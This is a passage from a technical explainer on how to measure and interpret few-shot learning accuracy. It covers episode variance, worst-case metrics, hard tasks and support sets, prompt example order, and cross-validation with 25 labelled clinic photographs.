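With smaller query sets, the extremes become almost meaningless. *Balanced Few-Shot Episodic Learning for Accurate Retinal Disease Diagnosis*, a 2025 paper, reports a mean accuracy of 44.0% and a best of 90.0% over 100 episodes with ten query images each. The paper takes the best result as a sign of what the method can do when the support images represent their classes well. But if all 100 models had a true accuracy of exactly 44%, there would still be about a 31% chance that at least one got nine or more of its ten images right.

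Wang and colleagues tested with one query image per episode. In that case the formula reduces to s² = A(1 − A). The true spread σ drops out, so their results can't show how much accuracy varies from task to task.

### Worst scores depend on the number of episodes

The more episodes a researcher runs, the lower the worst episode's accuracy will usually be. The table below, another new calculation, shows the expected worst accuracy for LR-DC after different numbers of episodes, assuming a normal curve with the method's mean and standard deviation.

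| Episodes | ± figure for the mean | Expected worst episode | Expected mean of the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.01 | 43% | 54% |
| 500 | 0.90 | 37% | 54% |
| 2,000 | 0.45 | 33% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 29% | 54% |

Under a normal curve, the expected worst score in 500 episodes is almost exactly the 37.33% that Fu and colleagues found, so the curve fits this case well. With 10,000 episodes, the expected worst score for the same method would be eight points lower. Worst-case scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same number of episodes and the same number of query images per episode. ACC10 also depends on the number of episodes, because the ten worst are 2% of 500 but only 0.1% of 10,000.

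The minimum is also unstable because it depends on a single episode. Under the same assumptions, its standard deviation from one set of 500 episodes to the next is nearly 4 points, compared with about 0.7 points for the mean of the worst 20%. Fu and colleagues consider worst-case accuracy more stable than the mean because ACC1, ACC10 and ACC100 rank methods in almost the same order. In their main 1-shot results, however, the three best earlier methods are within 0.14 points of each other on ACC100, and LR-DC moves back ahead of S2M2_R.

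A percentile stays roughly the same as the number of episodes grows. The 5th percentile is the accuracy below which 5% of episodes fall, and for LR-DC it would be about 52%. However, it doesn't show how far below 52% those episodes fall. If accuracy on all of them dropped to 20%, the 5th percentile would hardly change.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean accuracy over the worst X% of episodes, for a stated X, so it reflects how severe the failures are. ACC100 over 500 episodes is the CVaR for the worst 20%, and for LR-DC it is 53.54%. Biomedical researchers have used the same measure for the worst 20% of support draws. It gives a user a fair idea of an unlucky result, but the worst 20% includes many episodes that are only mediocre. Measuring rarer failures requires a smaller percentage and more episodes.

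None of these measures can reveal a failure that the sample missed. If 1% of episodes fail badly, three random episodes have a 97% chance of including none of them. Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Lie of the Average*, found a similar problem in class-incremental learning, where a model learns new classes in stages. Researchers usually test three to five random orders of the classes. Lai and colleagues tested all 90 possible orders of a small problem, and the easiest and hardest differed by up to 20 points. They recommend using the similarity between classes to choose an easy and a hard order, instead of sampling orders at random.

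### Episodes that share images

The formula for h assumes that the episodes are independent, but episodes drawn from a small benchmark reuse the same images. The test split of DTD, a collection of photographs of textures, has 840 images. A 5-way 5-shot episode with 15 query images per class uses 100 of them, so at most eight episodes can avoid sharing images. An experiment with 600 episodes uses each image about 70 times on average.

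Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled It Again*, measured how much reusing images across episodes changes the result. They trained a logistic-regression classifier on embeddings from CLIP, a vision-language model. On DTD, the score was 79.59 ± 0.52 over 600 episodes that shared images. It was 84.00 ± 4.50 when they used each image only once and stopped when the images ran out.

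The first interval shows how much the mean would change if someone drew more episodes from the same 840 photographs. The second allows for new photographs of textures, which is closer to what most readers want to know, since a clinic's next patients will not be in any benchmark. The spread between episodes is similar in both experiments, about 6.5 points with shared images and 5 without, so the second interval is wider mainly because it uses far fewer episodes.

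On very large datasets, by contrast, the interval is narrower when episodes share no images. Quickdraw has 7.7 million test drawings, enough for many more than 600 separate episodes, and its interval was ±0.66 with shared images and ±0.36 without.

MiniImageNet is much closer to the small end. Its 20 test classes have 12,000 images, enough for 150 separate 1-shot episodes of 80 images each. With the spread that Fu and colleagues measured for LR-DC, the ± figure for 150 episodes would be more than 1.6 points, and running thousands of overlapping episodes would not reduce it. Even this interval may be too narrow for a reader with new classes, because Lafargue and colleagues allow the same class to appear in several episodes with different images.

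### Comparing methods on the same episodes

Wider intervals overlap more often, which makes it harder to tell which of two methods is better. Lafargue and colleagues recommend paired tests, in which the researcher tests both methods on the same episodes and analyses the difference in accuracy on each one. An episode that is hard for one method is often hard for the other, and subtracting removes much of the effect of this shared difficulty.

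If two methods' accuracies have the same standard deviation s and a correlation of r, the standard deviation of their difference is s√(2(1 − r)). Lafargue and colleagues found a correlation of 0.675 between two methods on photographs of traffic signs. At that correlation, a paired test needs about a third as many episodes as an unpaired one for the same precision.

Without shared images, 57 of the 135 comparisons were conclusive with separate intervals for each method, and 94 were conclusive with paired tests. On the traffic signs, one conclusion was reversed. The usual intervals with shared images favoured fine-tuning a network called DINO, while the paired test without shared images favoured a nearest-prototype classifier on CLIP embeddings.

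Paired tests are becoming easier to find. *RepICL* (2026), which presents a method for classifying embeddings from many networks, tests every method on the same 1,000 episodes for each combination of network and dataset. Luo and colleagues ran paired tests over 6,000 tasks and found that elaborate ways of adapting a model often had a negligible advantage over fine-tuning all its weights.

Even a conclusive difference between means may matter little for one task. The method of Li and colleagues beats its predecessor by 1.72 points on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet. If the two methods' accuracies were as correlated as those in the traffic-sign example, the new method would do better in only about 60% of episodes. A clinic choosing between them would have good reason to prefer the new method, but it couldn't be sure of getting a better model.

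### More episodes or more query images

Researchers with limited time can run more episodes or test each fitted model on more images. Dividing the earlier formula by the number of episodes n gives the variance of the mean:

Var(A) = (1/n) · [A(1 − A)/m + (1 − 1/m)σ²]

Running more episodes reduces both parts of the variance, but adding query images reduces only the chance part, so the variance approaches σ²/n as m grows. Landolsi and Kahl needed this result because their method generates thousands of artificial training images and takes more than six hours per episode on one graphics processor. The usual 600 episodes would have taken about 160 days.

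They therefore used all 595 remaining images of each class as query images, which gave 2,975 per episode instead of 75. Their method had a mean of about 93% and a true spread of about 2.8 points. By the formula, 118 episodes would match the precision of an older method tested on 600, so they used 120. The ± figure was 0.50, compared with 0.48 for the older method.

Large query sets help much more in judging single tasks than in estimating the average. For LR-DC with 500 episodes, going from 75 query images per episode to about 3,000 would reduce the ± figure for average accuracy only from 0.90 to 0.77, but it would cut the chance error in each episode's score from 5.3 points to 0.8. A score of 37% would then nearly always mean a bad model.

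When images are scarce and episodes may not share them, small query sets give the most precise estimate of mean accuracy because they leave enough images for more episodes. Lafargue and colleagues found the narrowest intervals with one query image per class in 1-shot tests, about five in 5-shot tests and about seven in 10-shot tests. Query sets this small are sensible for ranking methods, but they leave each episode's own accuracy very uncertain. Researchers who want precise estimates of both mean and single-task accuracy may have to run two experiments.

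### What a paper should report

Even an accurate figure for the spread combines the risk of a hard task with the risk of an unlucky support set. The clinic has a fixed task, so it needs to know how much accuracy varies between support sets for a task like its own. Testing each task with only one support set cannot show this.

Dubey (2024), in *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, shows that relying on a single sample of data can be misleading. He compared two ways of preparing language models for 25 text-classification tasks and found no consistent difference when he repeated each task with 20 random samples. He then kept only one sample per task, as many benchmarks do, and redid the analysis 500 times with different samples. In 47% of these analyses, one of the two ways appeared significantly better.

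To judge the risk on a single task, a reader needs a paper to give:

- the number of episodes, the number of query images in each, and whether episodes share images
- the standard deviation of accuracy across episodes as well as the interval for the mean
- a low percentile, or the mean over a stated worst share such as 20%
- results from several support draws for each fixed task
- the accuracy, classes and support images of every episode, with the same episodes for all methods

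## Why particular tasks and training examples fail

A few-shot model can do badly in an episode for two reasons. The task may be hard, because its classes look alike or are unlike anything in the model's earlier training. Or the support draw may be unlucky, and a different handful of images would have given a good model. Suppose a clinic fits a model to each of two tasks four times, with new support photographs each time:

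| Task | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chickenpox or monkeypox | 59% | 62% | 58% | 61% | 60% |
| Burn or bruise | 79% | 45% | 76% | 40% | 60% |

Both tasks have a mean accuracy of 60%. Another five photographs of the same kind will not fix the first task. It needs a better pretrained network, far more examples or a different diagnostic test, whereas better photographs are enough for the second.

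### Hard tasks

Dhillon, Chaudhari and colleagues (2019), in *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification*, proposed a measure of how hard an episode is. They take a reference network trained on ImageNet and average its outputs over the support images of each class. They then compare every query image with these class averages and turn the similarities into probabilities. If pⱼ is the probability that query image j gets for its correct class, the hardness of an episode with m query images is

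Ω = (1/m) · Σⱼ log[(1 − pⱼ) / pⱼ]

An image with pⱼ = 0.5 adds 0 to the sum, one with 0.9 adds −2.2, and one with 0.1 adds +2.2. Hardness does not depend on the few-shot method under test, because the reference network stays the same. Across episodes with 5 to 160 classes, accuracy fell roughly linearly as hardness rose. The paper's own fine-tuning method clearly beat a simpler one on easy episodes, but the two were about equal on hard ones.

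A clinic cannot calculate Ω in advance because the formula requires labelled query images. Ω also does not distinguish between the two causes of failure, since a bad support set and similar classes both raise it.

Choosing the classes deliberately gives cleaner evidence about task difficulty. *Expert Training* (2020) sorted 5-way 5-shot test tasks into easy and hard ones by the meaning of their classes. A method related to MAML scored 81.92% on the easy tasks, 67.46% on random ones and 58.59% on the hard ones. The support images were random throughout, so the 23-point gap between easy and hard tasks comes from the choice of classes.

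Accuracy also depends on how closely the test classes resemble the earlier training data. The benchmarks CIFAR-FS and FC100 use the same 100 classes of small photographs, but FC100's test classes have less in common with its training classes. *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data* (Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun, 2021) reports results on both for MetaOptNet-SVM, which fits a linear classifier to embeddings from a meta-learned network. With one example per class, its accuracy averaged 70.79% on CIFAR-FS and 38.19% on FC100. Some of that difference may arise because FC100's test classes are also more like one another.

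In *On Hard Episodes in Meta-Learning*, Basu, Sharaf and colleagues (2021) ranked 1,000 random test episodes by the model's loss on the query images, a measure of error that also counts how confident the model was. On three benchmarks and with several methods, accuracy differed by about 50 points between the highest-loss episode and the lowest-loss one.

They also report that the method with the best average is not always the best on hard episodes. With prototypical networks on miniImageNet, for example, a larger network did best on average but not on the hardest episode. One episode is weak evidence, and in their own 1-shot results for the 30 hardest episodes, the larger network scored 26.2% and the smaller one 20.2%. R2D2, another meta-learner, is a better example. On CIFAR-FS, the larger network averaged 70.0% and the smaller one 67.6%, but on the 30 hardest episodes the larger network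 scored 30.6% and the smaller one 32.2%.

Some hard episodes had been easier earlier in training. On miniImageNet, final accuracy on the 15 hardest episodes was up to 15 points below its earlier peak, which Basu and colleagues describe as forgetting. At least part of the drop is probably a selection effect, because they picked these episodes for their high loss at the end of training.

Inspection of the images in hard episodes often revealed a mismatch between the support and query images. In one episode, the model misclassified electric guitars when the query photographs also showed people. Electric guitars are not an especially hard class, and support photographs with people might have prevented these errors.

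### Searching for the worst support set

Agarwal and colleagues measured how much damage the support images alone can do. They kept the task fixed and searched for the images that gave the worst model. Each class had 600 images, which they split into 400 candidates for the support set and 200 query images. They illustrate the search on a 1-shot task with the classes snail, red pepper, bed, plain (the landscape) and telephone:

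1. Pick one random image of each class.
2. Try each of the 400 snails in turn, refit the classifier and score it on the query images. The first snail gave 73.5% and the worst gave 53.8%. Keep the worst.
3. Do the same with the 400 red peppers, which brought accuracy down to 37%.
4. Go on through the beds, plains and telephones. The final five images gave an accuracy of 2.9%.

One pass takes 2,000 fits, whereas testing every combination would take about 10 trillion. Agarwal and colleagues ran three passes per task. The search can miss the very worst set, so the true minimum may be lower still. They ran it in the other direction to find the best sets. For MetaOptNet-SVM on CIFAR-FS, the averages over tasks were:

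| Examples per class | Worst set found | Random sets | Best set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.27% | 70.79% | 87.65% |
| 5 | 14.92% | 83.98% | 93.36% |
| 10 | 22.24% | 87.11% | 93.56% |

A model with 5% accuracy does far worse than the 20% expected from guessing. The other five methods tested also fell to about 5% or 6% in the 1-shot test. The harmful images were correctly labelled and mostly looked ordinary. In the snail task, only a mobile phone labelled "telephone" and a grey picture of a plain seemed at all odd.

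These results show that very bad support sets exist among ordinary images, but not how often a random draw produces one. On one task, 3,335 of the 3,991 sets that the search tried gave less than 50% accuracy, but the search was designed to find bad sets.

Basu and colleagues' random episodes give a better idea of how often such failures occur. They also tested MetaOptNet on CIFAR-FS and got almost the same averages as Agarwal and colleagues, 70.8% with one example per class and 84.0% with five. On the 30 hardest of 1,000 random episodes, it averaged 37.2% and 69.2%. The worst sets that Agarwal and colleagues found by searching were 32 points lower than this with one example per class and 54 points lower with five, even though some of the hardest random episodes also had hard classes.

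### Class margins

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the bad sets to the margins between classes. Suppose a single number describes each photograph, with chickenpox spread evenly between 0 and 4 and measles between 6 and 10. A boundary at 5 separates them. A classifier with one example of each puts its boundary halfway between the two examples. If the examples are at 0 and 6, the boundary is at 3, and a quarter of chickenpox photographs are misclassified as measles. If measles ran from 8 to 12 instead, no pair of examples could cause an error, because the gap would be as wide as each class.

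Real embeddings have many more dimensions (2,560 here), and the line between two examples can point in the wrong direction. On one test task, the classes were easy to separate, since a linear classifier trained on all 400 candidates per class reached 94.3% accuracy. Training on the worst single examples gave only 2.9%.

They also prove a sufficient condition for safety. Let two classes form round clouds in d dimensions, each with standard deviation σ in every direction and its centre at a distance μ from the midpoint between them. If

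μ = (d + √(2dt) + 2t) · σ

for some t > 0, then a classifier fitted to one random example per class has an error rate of at most Φ(−d − √(2dt) − 2t), with probability at least (1 − e⁻ᵗ)². Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 2,560 and t = 3, the guarantee holds with 90% probability but requires a μ of about 2,690 standard deviations.

That requirement is much stricter than necessary, since points in such a cloud typically lie only about √d, or 51, standard deviations from its centre. The theorem still supports the main idea that learning from one example requires much wider gaps between classes than learning from hundreds.

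### Misleading cues

A model can also learn the wrong feature from its support set. If the clinic photographed all five of its measles patients on a blue sheet, the model might learn to recognise the sheet. *Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2024) presents FewSTAB, a benchmark that creates this situation on purpose.

They first caption every test image with a vision-language model and treat the nouns and adjectives in each caption as the image's attributes. For each class in a task, they pick an attribute at random, such as water for lions. All the support images of lions then show water, and none show the attributes picked for the other classes. The query images of lions show no water and, where possible, show another class's attribute. A model that has learned to identify lions by water will misclassify these query images, and it may assign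 them to the class whose attribute they show.

Zheng and colleagues scored each task by the accuracy on its worst class and averaged the scores over 3,000 tasks. In 5-shot tests on miniImageNet, prototypical networks fell from 51.95% on random tasks to 32.07% on misleading ones. All ten methods they tested did worse on the misleading tasks.

Most of the drop in accuracy seems to come from cues that point to a wrong class, rather than from lions without water being unusual pictures that are hard for any model. In the study's own comparison, removing only the class's own attribute from the query images lowered accuracy by an average of 5.13 points over the ten methods. When the attributes of other classes were also added, the average drop was 13.30 points.

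Two of their other conclusions are less convincing. They say that the tasks reveal new differences between methods, but the methods rank in almost the same order as on random tasks, with rank correlations of 0.90 or more. They also say that five examples per class bring out the bias more strongly than one, because accuracy drops by more percentage points. But prototypical networks on miniImageNet lost nearly the same proportion of their worst-class accuracy in both cases, 36% with one example and 38% with five. This does imply that adding more examples with the same misleading cue doesn't fix the problem, so four more photographs on the blue sheet would not help the clinic.

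### Stronger pretrained models

Most of this evidence comes from small networks trained on small images. In *Hard-Meta-Dataset++*, Basu, Stanley and colleagues (2023) tested much larger pretrained networks. To find bad support sets quickly, they gave every candidate image a weight, adjusted the weights to increase the loss on the query images, and kept the images with the highest weights. This method is at least 20 times faster than the search by Agarwal and colleagues. They used it to build 2,400 difficult tasks from several image collections.

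Every model tested scored about 20 to 30 points lower on the difficult tasks from Meta-Dataset than on the usual random ones. For one large network, fine-tuning all the weights led to a drop of about 30 points, compared with about 20 for the nearest-prototype method. With so few images, being able to change every weight may be a disadvantage when the images are bad.

CLIP's image network ranked only sixth on ordinary tasks, but when fine-tuned it had the highest accuracy on the difficult ones. This suggests that training on images with text makes a model more robust. However, the researchers had searched for the sets using a DINO network, which is trained differently, and sets chosen to lower one kind of network's accuracy may have less effect on another kind.

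The "difficult tasks" are mainly unlucky support sets, because the search changes the support images but not the classes. In one collection, the query photographs were limited to front and back views of objects, and the search picked mostly side views for the support set. In another, of videos filmed by blind people, the support and query images of difficult tasks differed more in problems such as blur and poor framing.

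Newer studies often report stable results, but from very few draws of training examples. Results for *FSDAM* (2025), a vision-language system that predicts where drivers look, varied little over three support sets. *Steering to the Point* (2026), which adapts models that outline objects in images, tested three draws on each of six datasets and improved on text prompts alone in all 18 runs. The gains were fairly steady on five datasets, but on the sixth they ranged from 0.139 to 0.271 in Dice, a score from 0 to 1 for how well two outlines overlap. *LAMP* (2026), another method for vision-language models, also uses three draws.

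If one support set in ten is bad, a study that draws three has a 73% chance of missing the problem. With twenty draws, the number Kang and colleagues used on medical images, the chance falls to 12%. The three-draw studies therefore provide little evidence about unlucky support sets. Luo and colleagues found a 30-point range with DINOv2 on satellite photographs, which suggests that unlucky support sets still affect modern networks.

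### Examples in a language model's prompt

Both the content and the order of the labelled examples in a language model's prompt can matter. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, cite a 2021 study where just reordering the examples changed GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. They measured the effects of content and order on newer models with up to 27 billion parameters and on GPT-5 Nano. For each dataset, they drew ten sets of examples, put each set in ten different orders, and scored every prompt on the same 500 test questions.

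The standard deviation of accuracy was 2.0 points between orders of the same examples and 2.3 points between sets of examples, but for GPT-5 Nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples. These effects are much smaller than those for GPT-3 or for image classifiers with one example per class. The tasks may partly explain this, since a language model hardly needs examples to sort news stories into familiar classes such as "sports" and "business". The spread could be larger for classes that are new to the model. The tests also leave out the largest models.

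The same study tested up to 128 orders of the examples on separate labelled questions to find a good one. For classification, the chosen order reached 99% of the accuracy of the best one. But the search needed about 250 labelled questions to work reliably, so a clinic with 25 labelled cases could not use it, and even a clinic with 250 would have better uses for them. An order that suited one dataset was also no better than a random one on another.

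*Delta-KNN* (2025) selects the examples predicted to help most with each case. In detecting Alzheimer's disease with four examples, it had a higher average accuracy across all 24 possible orders than rival selection methods, and its accuracy varied less between orders.

Adding examples to a prompt makes their order matter less in some tasks and more in others. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) used up to 128 examples in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*. As they added examples, accuracy depended less on order in classification, which agrees with earlier research, but more on order in mathematics and other reasoning tasks, where each example included a worked solution. Models without built-in reasoning often got worse with more examples, while reasoning models generally improved.

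### Choosing examples and averaging models

In the search by Agarwal and colleagues, the best support sets reached 87.65% accuracy on CIFAR-FS with one image per class, more than the 83.98% from five random images per class. But the search used 1,000 labelled query images to find them, and people cannot easily spot a harmful image by eye. A clinic can instead vary its photographs in the ways that future ones will vary, with different angles, lighting, cameras and backgrounds for every condition. The mismatches in Hard-Meta-Dataset++ and FewSTAB support this advice, although neither study tested it as a remedy.

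A user with a larger pool of labelled examples can choose different ones for each new case. Chung and colleagues found that the most similar examples worked better than the least similar ones for sorting bank customers' questions, but worse for mathematics, because problems that look alike can need different solutions.

Another remedy, also part of Fu and colleagues' method, is to fit several models and average them. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (Roschkowski, 2025) applies this to adapters, small networks that adjust the embeddings of a frozen model. Roschkowski trains eight adapters with different random seeds and settings and averages their outputs. They can then be merged into one wider adapter that gives exactly the same result.

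With two examples per class, averaging adapters raised the mean accuracy of CLIP models over 11 datasets from 69.4% to 70.2% when the adapters' strength was tuned on extra labelled images, and from 65.9% to 68.2% when it was fixed too high. Averaging is therefore most useful to people without spare labels for tuning, which describes most few-shot users. It was less successful on unfamiliar kinds of images. On artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, averaging raised one CLIP model's accuracy from 66.97% with a single adapter to 68.08%, still below the 69.35% it scored with no adapter.

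All eight adapters learn from the same support images, which limits what averaging can do. If each model's output has an error with variance v, and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, the variance of the average of K models is

v · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

With ρ = 0.7 and K = 8, this is 0.74v, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.7v. The shared part of the error includes errors caused by flaws in the support set. If every measles photograph includes a blue sheet, all eight adapters may learn to treat the sheet as a sign of measles.

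### Training for the worst tasks

Researchers can also try to make a method robust during its earlier training. A variant of MAML, called task-robust MAML, chooses the starting weights θ to minimise the largest loss on any practice task instead of the average:

minimise over θ: maxᵢ Lᵢ(θ)

where Lᵢ(θ) is the loss on task i after adaptation. This puts all the weight on one task, which may be an oddity. A compromise is to minimise the CVaR of the losses, which *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (2025) uses as its measure of robustness. Both objectives protect the user only if robustness on practice tasks carries over to new ones.

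Training a model on difficult support sets may not make it more reliable on new classes. Agarwal and colleagues trained models on the worst support sets that their search could find, a form of adversarial training. For MetaOptNet-SVM on CIFAR-FS, worst-case accuracy rose from 9.74% to 93.47% on training tasks, but went from 5.27% to 4.97% on test tasks, which contain new classes. Adversarial training had moved the training classes far apart but had not widened the margins between the new classes.

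Basu and colleagues tried a milder version, drawing 40 random episodes at each step of training and learning only from the eight with the highest loss. In the 1-shot tests, this improved results on the 30 hardest test episodes for 12 of 15 combinations of method and dataset. The gains averaged 1.3 points in the 1-shot tests and about half a point in the 5-shot tests. Starting with easy episodes and moving on to hard ones generally did worse than ordinary training. *Expert Training*, which also takes hardness into account, raised accuracy on its hard tasks from 58.59% to 63.02%, with an uncertainty of about 2.7 points on each figure.

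More labelled examples improved accuracy on the hardest episodes far more than any of these methods. For MetaOptNet on CIFAR-FS, adversarial training raised accuracy on the 30 hardest 1-shot episodes from 37.2% to 37.9%. Accuracy on the 30 hardest episodes was 69.2% with ordinary training and five examples per class instead of one. A clinic with five conditions would need 20 more labelled photographs to go from one example per condition to five.

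## Estimating accuracy from the few labelled examples at hand

Once the clinic has fitted a model to its 25 photographs, it needs to know how often the model will be right about new patients. The model's accuracy on those 25 is no guide, because a model that has memorised its support set scores 100%, and the clinic has no query set to test on. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) proposes formal bounds on accuracy for this situation, but it is more common to train on some of the photographs and test on the others.

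### Four ways to split 25 photographs

Shimabucoro and colleagues compared four standard procedures. With five photographs of each of five conditions, they cost the clinic the following:

| Procedure | Models to fit | Training photographs per model | Test photographs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-out | 1 | 20 | 5 |
| 5-fold cross-validation | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Leave-one-out | 25 | 24 | 1 |
| Bootstrap | Often 100 or more | About 16 different ones | About 9 |

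In hold-out, the clinic sets aside one photograph of each of the five conditions, trains the model on the other 20, and counts how many of the five it classifies correctly. The estimated accuracy can only be 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%.

In 5-fold cross-validation, the clinic divides the photographs into five groups, each with one photograph of every condition. It trains on four groups, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every group has been the test set once. The estimated accuracy is the share of all 25 photographs classified correctly.

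Leave-one-out is the extreme case of the same idea. To keep as much training data as possible, the clinic fits 25 models, each on 24 of the 25 photographs, and tests each model on the one left out.

For the bootstrap, the clinic forms a training set by drawing 25 photographs at random from its 25, putting each one back before the next draw. Some photographs come up several times and others never. On average, the training set contains 16 different photographs, and the nine that were never drawn form the test set. The clinic repeats this many times and averages the results.

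Whichever procedure it uses, the clinic would normally discard these trial models and use one trained on all 25 photographs. The estimate therefore describes models trained on less data than the final one. With thousands of examples this hardly matters, but training on four photographs per condition instead of five can lower accuracy by a few percentage points.

### How far the estimates miss

Shimabucoro and colleagues tested the four procedures with five learning methods: prototypical networks (ProtoNet), MAML, R2D2, and the two simple classifiers on a pretrained network that Chen and colleagues had called Baseline and Baseline++. They used miniImageNet, CIFAR-FS and Meta-Album, a collection of 30 datasets from ten different domains. In each 5-way 5-shot episode, they gave the procedures only the support set and compared each estimate with the oracle accuracy. These are the results for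 ProtoNet on miniImageNet, where the oracle accuracy averaged 66.12%:

| Procedure | Average estimate | Mean absolute error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Hold-out | 63.73% | 16.55 |
| 5-fold cross-validation | 63.98% | 8.95 |
| Leave-one-out | 51.69% | 16.14 |
| Bootstrap | 37.67% | 26.46 |

The mean absolute error is the average distance between estimated and oracle accuracy, in either direction. Hold-out estimates are nearly right on average but far off in most single episodes. Bootstrap estimates are far too low in nearly every episode. The bootstrap's reported average estimate, 37.67%, and its mean absolute error cannot both be correct, because the error cannot be smaller than the gap between the average estimate and the average oracle accuracy, which is 28.45 points. An average estimate of 39.67% would fit the reported error almost exactly, so 37.67% may be a misprint.

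Most of the estimates were too low, and only four of the study's 60 average estimates exceeded the oracle accuracy, all for MAML. For the other four methods, 5-fold cross-validation underestimated accuracy by 0.8 to 2.2 points on average, about what one would expect from the smaller training sets. The researchers suggest that a pessimistic estimate may be acceptable in some situations. That is true when the bias is small and steady, but an estimate of about 38% for a model with 66% accuracy could lead the clinic to discard a useful model.

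For every method on every dataset, 5-fold cross-validation had the smallest mean absolute error of the four procedures:

| Method | CIFAR-FS | miniImageNet | Meta-Album |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.38 | 13.01 | 9.39 |
| Baseline++ | 12.49 | 11.51 | 9.32 |
| ProtoNet | 8.67 | 8.95 | 9.06 |
| MAML | 14.00 | 13.61 | 9.75 |
| R2D2 | 4.70 | 8.96 | 9.50 |

Shimabucoro and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that, whatever the method and procedure, the estimate has at least a 50% chance of being wrong by more than 10 points. If half of the errors were above 10 points, the mean error would be above 5 points even if all the others were zero. In their table, the mean error for R2D2 on CIFAR-FS is 4.70 points, so at most 47% of the errors can exceed 10 points.

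They base the claim on a plot of the errors on miniImageNet, where the table comes closer to supporting it. Even there, the mean error is 8.95 points, so only about 37% of the errors would exceed 10 points if they followed a normal curve. Later in the paper, they make the milder claim that the best combination is within 10 points about half the time. Errors of more than 10 points in one task out of three would still be too frequent for a clinic that has to decide whether to trust its model.

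### What 25 labels allow

A mean error of 9 points could be the fault of the procedure, or it could simply reflect how few labels there are. The following yardstick, a new calculation that is not in the paper, helps to separate the two. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 66% and someone tests it on 25 independent images. The standard error of the result is

√(0.66 · 0.34 / 25) ≈ 0.095

or 9.5 points, and the mean absolute error is about 7.6 points. This is the error from chance alone, with no loss of training data and a single fixed model.

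The oracle accuracy is also subject to chance. Shimabucoro and colleagues do not give the size of their query sets, but with the usual 75 images, the expected distance between estimate and oracle rises from 7.6 to about 8.7 points. The errors on miniImageNet, 8.95 for ProtoNet and 8.96 for R2D2, are barely higher, so 5-fold cross-validation is nearly as accurate as an estimate from 25 right-or-wrong answers can be. For hold-out, which has only five answers, the same calculation gives an error of about 17.5 points before allowing for chance in the oracle, close to the 16.55 in the table.

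The exception is R2D2 on CIFAR-FS, whose 4.70 is well below the yardstick. Its hold-out error on the same dataset is also oddly low, at 7.27 points, when five test images at an accuracy of 72% should give a mean error of about 17 points. Either these tests used more images than the others or the figures are wrong, so it would be unwise to choose R2D2 because of them.

The accuracy estimates for Baseline, Baseline++ and MAML have errors of 11.5 to 14 points on CIFAR-FS and miniImageNet, clearly larger than having only 25 labels makes unavoidable. Shimabucoro and colleagues think the stability of the learning method matters. If removing five photographs changes the fitted model a great deal, the accuracy of the trial models is a poor guide to that of the final one. They consider ProtoNet the most stable of the five methods, and the errors in its estimates are consistently among the lowest.

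An alternative to testing on the support set is to quote the benchmark average for every task. If the study used the usual 600 episodes, its confidence intervals imply that ProtoNet's oracle accuracy had a standard deviation of about 8.4 points on miniImageNet and 21 points on Meta-Album. Quoting the average would then be wrong by about 6.7 points on miniImageNet, which is less than the 8.95 of cross-validation. On Meta-Album, whose tasks vary far more, it would be wrong by about 17 points, against 9.06 for cross-validation. The clinic's task comes from no benchmark, so it is closer to the Meta-Album case, and the clinic has good reason to run cross-validation.

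More labels reduce the error only slowly. With 20 photographs per condition, or 100 in all, the measure of error falls from 7.6 to 3.8 points. Shimabucoro and colleagues found that errors shrank as they added examples but remained substantial up to 20 per class.

### Why leave-one-out fails

In these experiments, leave-one-out did much worse than 5-fold cross-validation, although textbooks often recommend it for small datasets because it sacrifices so little training data. MAML had an average oracle accuracy of 69.51% on CIFAR-FS, but leave-one-out estimated it at 16.79%, below the 20% expected from guessing.

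Shimabucoro and colleagues blame class imbalance. When the clinic leaves out a photograph of measles, the model trains on four photographs of measles and five of every other condition. The test photograph therefore always belongs to the condition with the fewest training examples. If the model even slightly favours conditions with more training examples, that bias works against the right answer in all 25 tests.

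*Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* gives an extreme example of leave-one-out cross-validation underestimating accuracy. The dataset has 50 positive and 50 negative cases, and the classifier always predicts the more common class in its training data, so its true accuracy is 50%. When a positive case is left out, 49 positives and 50 negatives remain, so the classifier predicts "negative" and is wrong. When a negative case is left out, it predicts "positive" and is also wrong, so leave-one-out estimates its accuracy as 0%.

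To test their explanation, Shimabucoro and colleagues kept the size of the support set fixed and divided it among more and more classes, so that each image left out was a larger share of its class. The error of leave-one-out grew, which fits the explanation but does not prove it, since tasks with more classes are also harder. Imbalance is probably not the only cause of the error. Leave-one-out estimated the accuracy of Baseline++ at 63.80% on CIFAR-FS and 21.28% on miniImageNet, although the imbalance was the same and the oracle accuracies were only seven points apart.

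Cleaner evidence comes from Austin, Pe’er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*. They prove that the effect is present in any dataset. Let N examples have labels of 0 or 1 with an average of μ. Without example j, the average label of the training set is

(μN − yⱼ) / (N − 1)

which is lower when yⱼ is 1 and higher when it is 0. The average label in training and the label of the test example thus have a correlation of exactly −1. On purely random data, where a fair score is 0.5, leave-one-out gave logistic regression an average of 0.23. The score here is the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

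Their remedy is to remove one further example of every other class, at random, so that all training sets have the same balance. On 49 public datasets, this raised the median AUC from 0.74 to 0.81. In simulations, the bias was larger when there were more classes and when the classes were harder to tell apart, and few-shot tasks often have both features. But for the clinic, the remedy cancels the advantage of leave-one-out, because each model would train on four photographs of every condition, just as in 5-fold cross-validation.

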